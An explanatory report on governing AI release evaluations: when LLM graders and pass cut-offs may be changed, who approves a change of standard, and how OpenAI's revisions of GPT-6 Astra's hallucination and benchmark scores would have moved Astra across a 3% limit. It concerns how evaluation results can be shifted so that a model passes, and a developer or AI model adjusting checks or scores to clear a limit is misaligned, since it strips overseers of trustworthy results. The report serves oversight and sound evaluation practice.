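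However, a grader that nobody may change can keep making the same mistakes. Experts reviewed 58 of this grader's verdicts and considered 5 wrong. In all 5, the grader had rejected code for lacking details that were not in the task description. The researchers also had to change the grader or the expected ranking of models three times while developing their first benchmark. xAI's MASK test had a similar flaw if it counted obvious role-play as lying.

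Separate rules for changing the cut-off and changing the standard can meet both concerns. A developer could be allowed to replace a grader and recalculate the cut-off if it follows a procedure it published in advance, uses outputs from earlier systems, and finishes before it scores the new model. Changing the standard, for instance from 5% to 7% serious errors, would require approval from someone who doesn't benefit from the release. Forbidding developers from relaxing the cut-off wouldn't work, because a new grader may need a looser one to mark the same standard.

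The developer should also publish results under both graders, so that outsiders can see the effect of the change. An independent evaluator could also hold the labelled outputs and calculate the new cut-off itself. This would take time and money, and the evaluator would need access to outputs that may be confidential, but it seems justified for limits on severe risks.

Official guidance supports parts of this procedure. The International Network recommends validating LLM judges against human judgements on a representative sample. It also recommends that evaluators who refine an evaluation record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. This guidance builds on a NIST document whose draft was open for public comment until March 31, 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The Network's guidance covers running evaluations and doesn't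 specify who may change a release limit.

### The revisions to Astra's scores

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra shows why a record of changes matters. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived versions of the company's announcement from September 3 with the version online the next day. Several scores had changed, and some had changed back:

| Score | First version | Later on September 3 | September 4 |
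|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model checkpoint, the software around the model and the particular run. It said it had corrected the numbers to reflect its best estimate of the available models' performance. It was considering returning Sol's score on one cybersecurity test from 11.5% to 5.5%, because the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers couldn't use. OpenAI didn't name a change of grader as a reason for any of the revisions. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, an outside evaluation specialist, told Forlini that grading settings typically still change before a launch, but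 he was speaking generally.

The revisions didn't all favour Astra. Two of Anthropic's models gained on a health benchmark, for example. But with a 3% limit on hallucinations, Astra would have failed in the first version, passed in the next and failed again a day later. For comparing Astra with Sol, the difference between their hallucination rates would have been more stable than the ratio. The difference fell from 8.0 points in the first version to 7.4 in the next, while the ratio of Sol's rate to Astra's rose from 2.9 to 4.7.

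Chen would like companies to report what changed in an assessment whenever they revise a score. Readers would also need to know how many items the test has. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, pointed out that Astra's system card doesn't give this number for the hallucination benchmark. With 100 independent items, a rate of 4.2% has a standard error of about 2 points, so a fall to 2% could easily be chance. With 1,000 items, the standard error is about 0.6 points, and the same fall would be unlikely to be chance.
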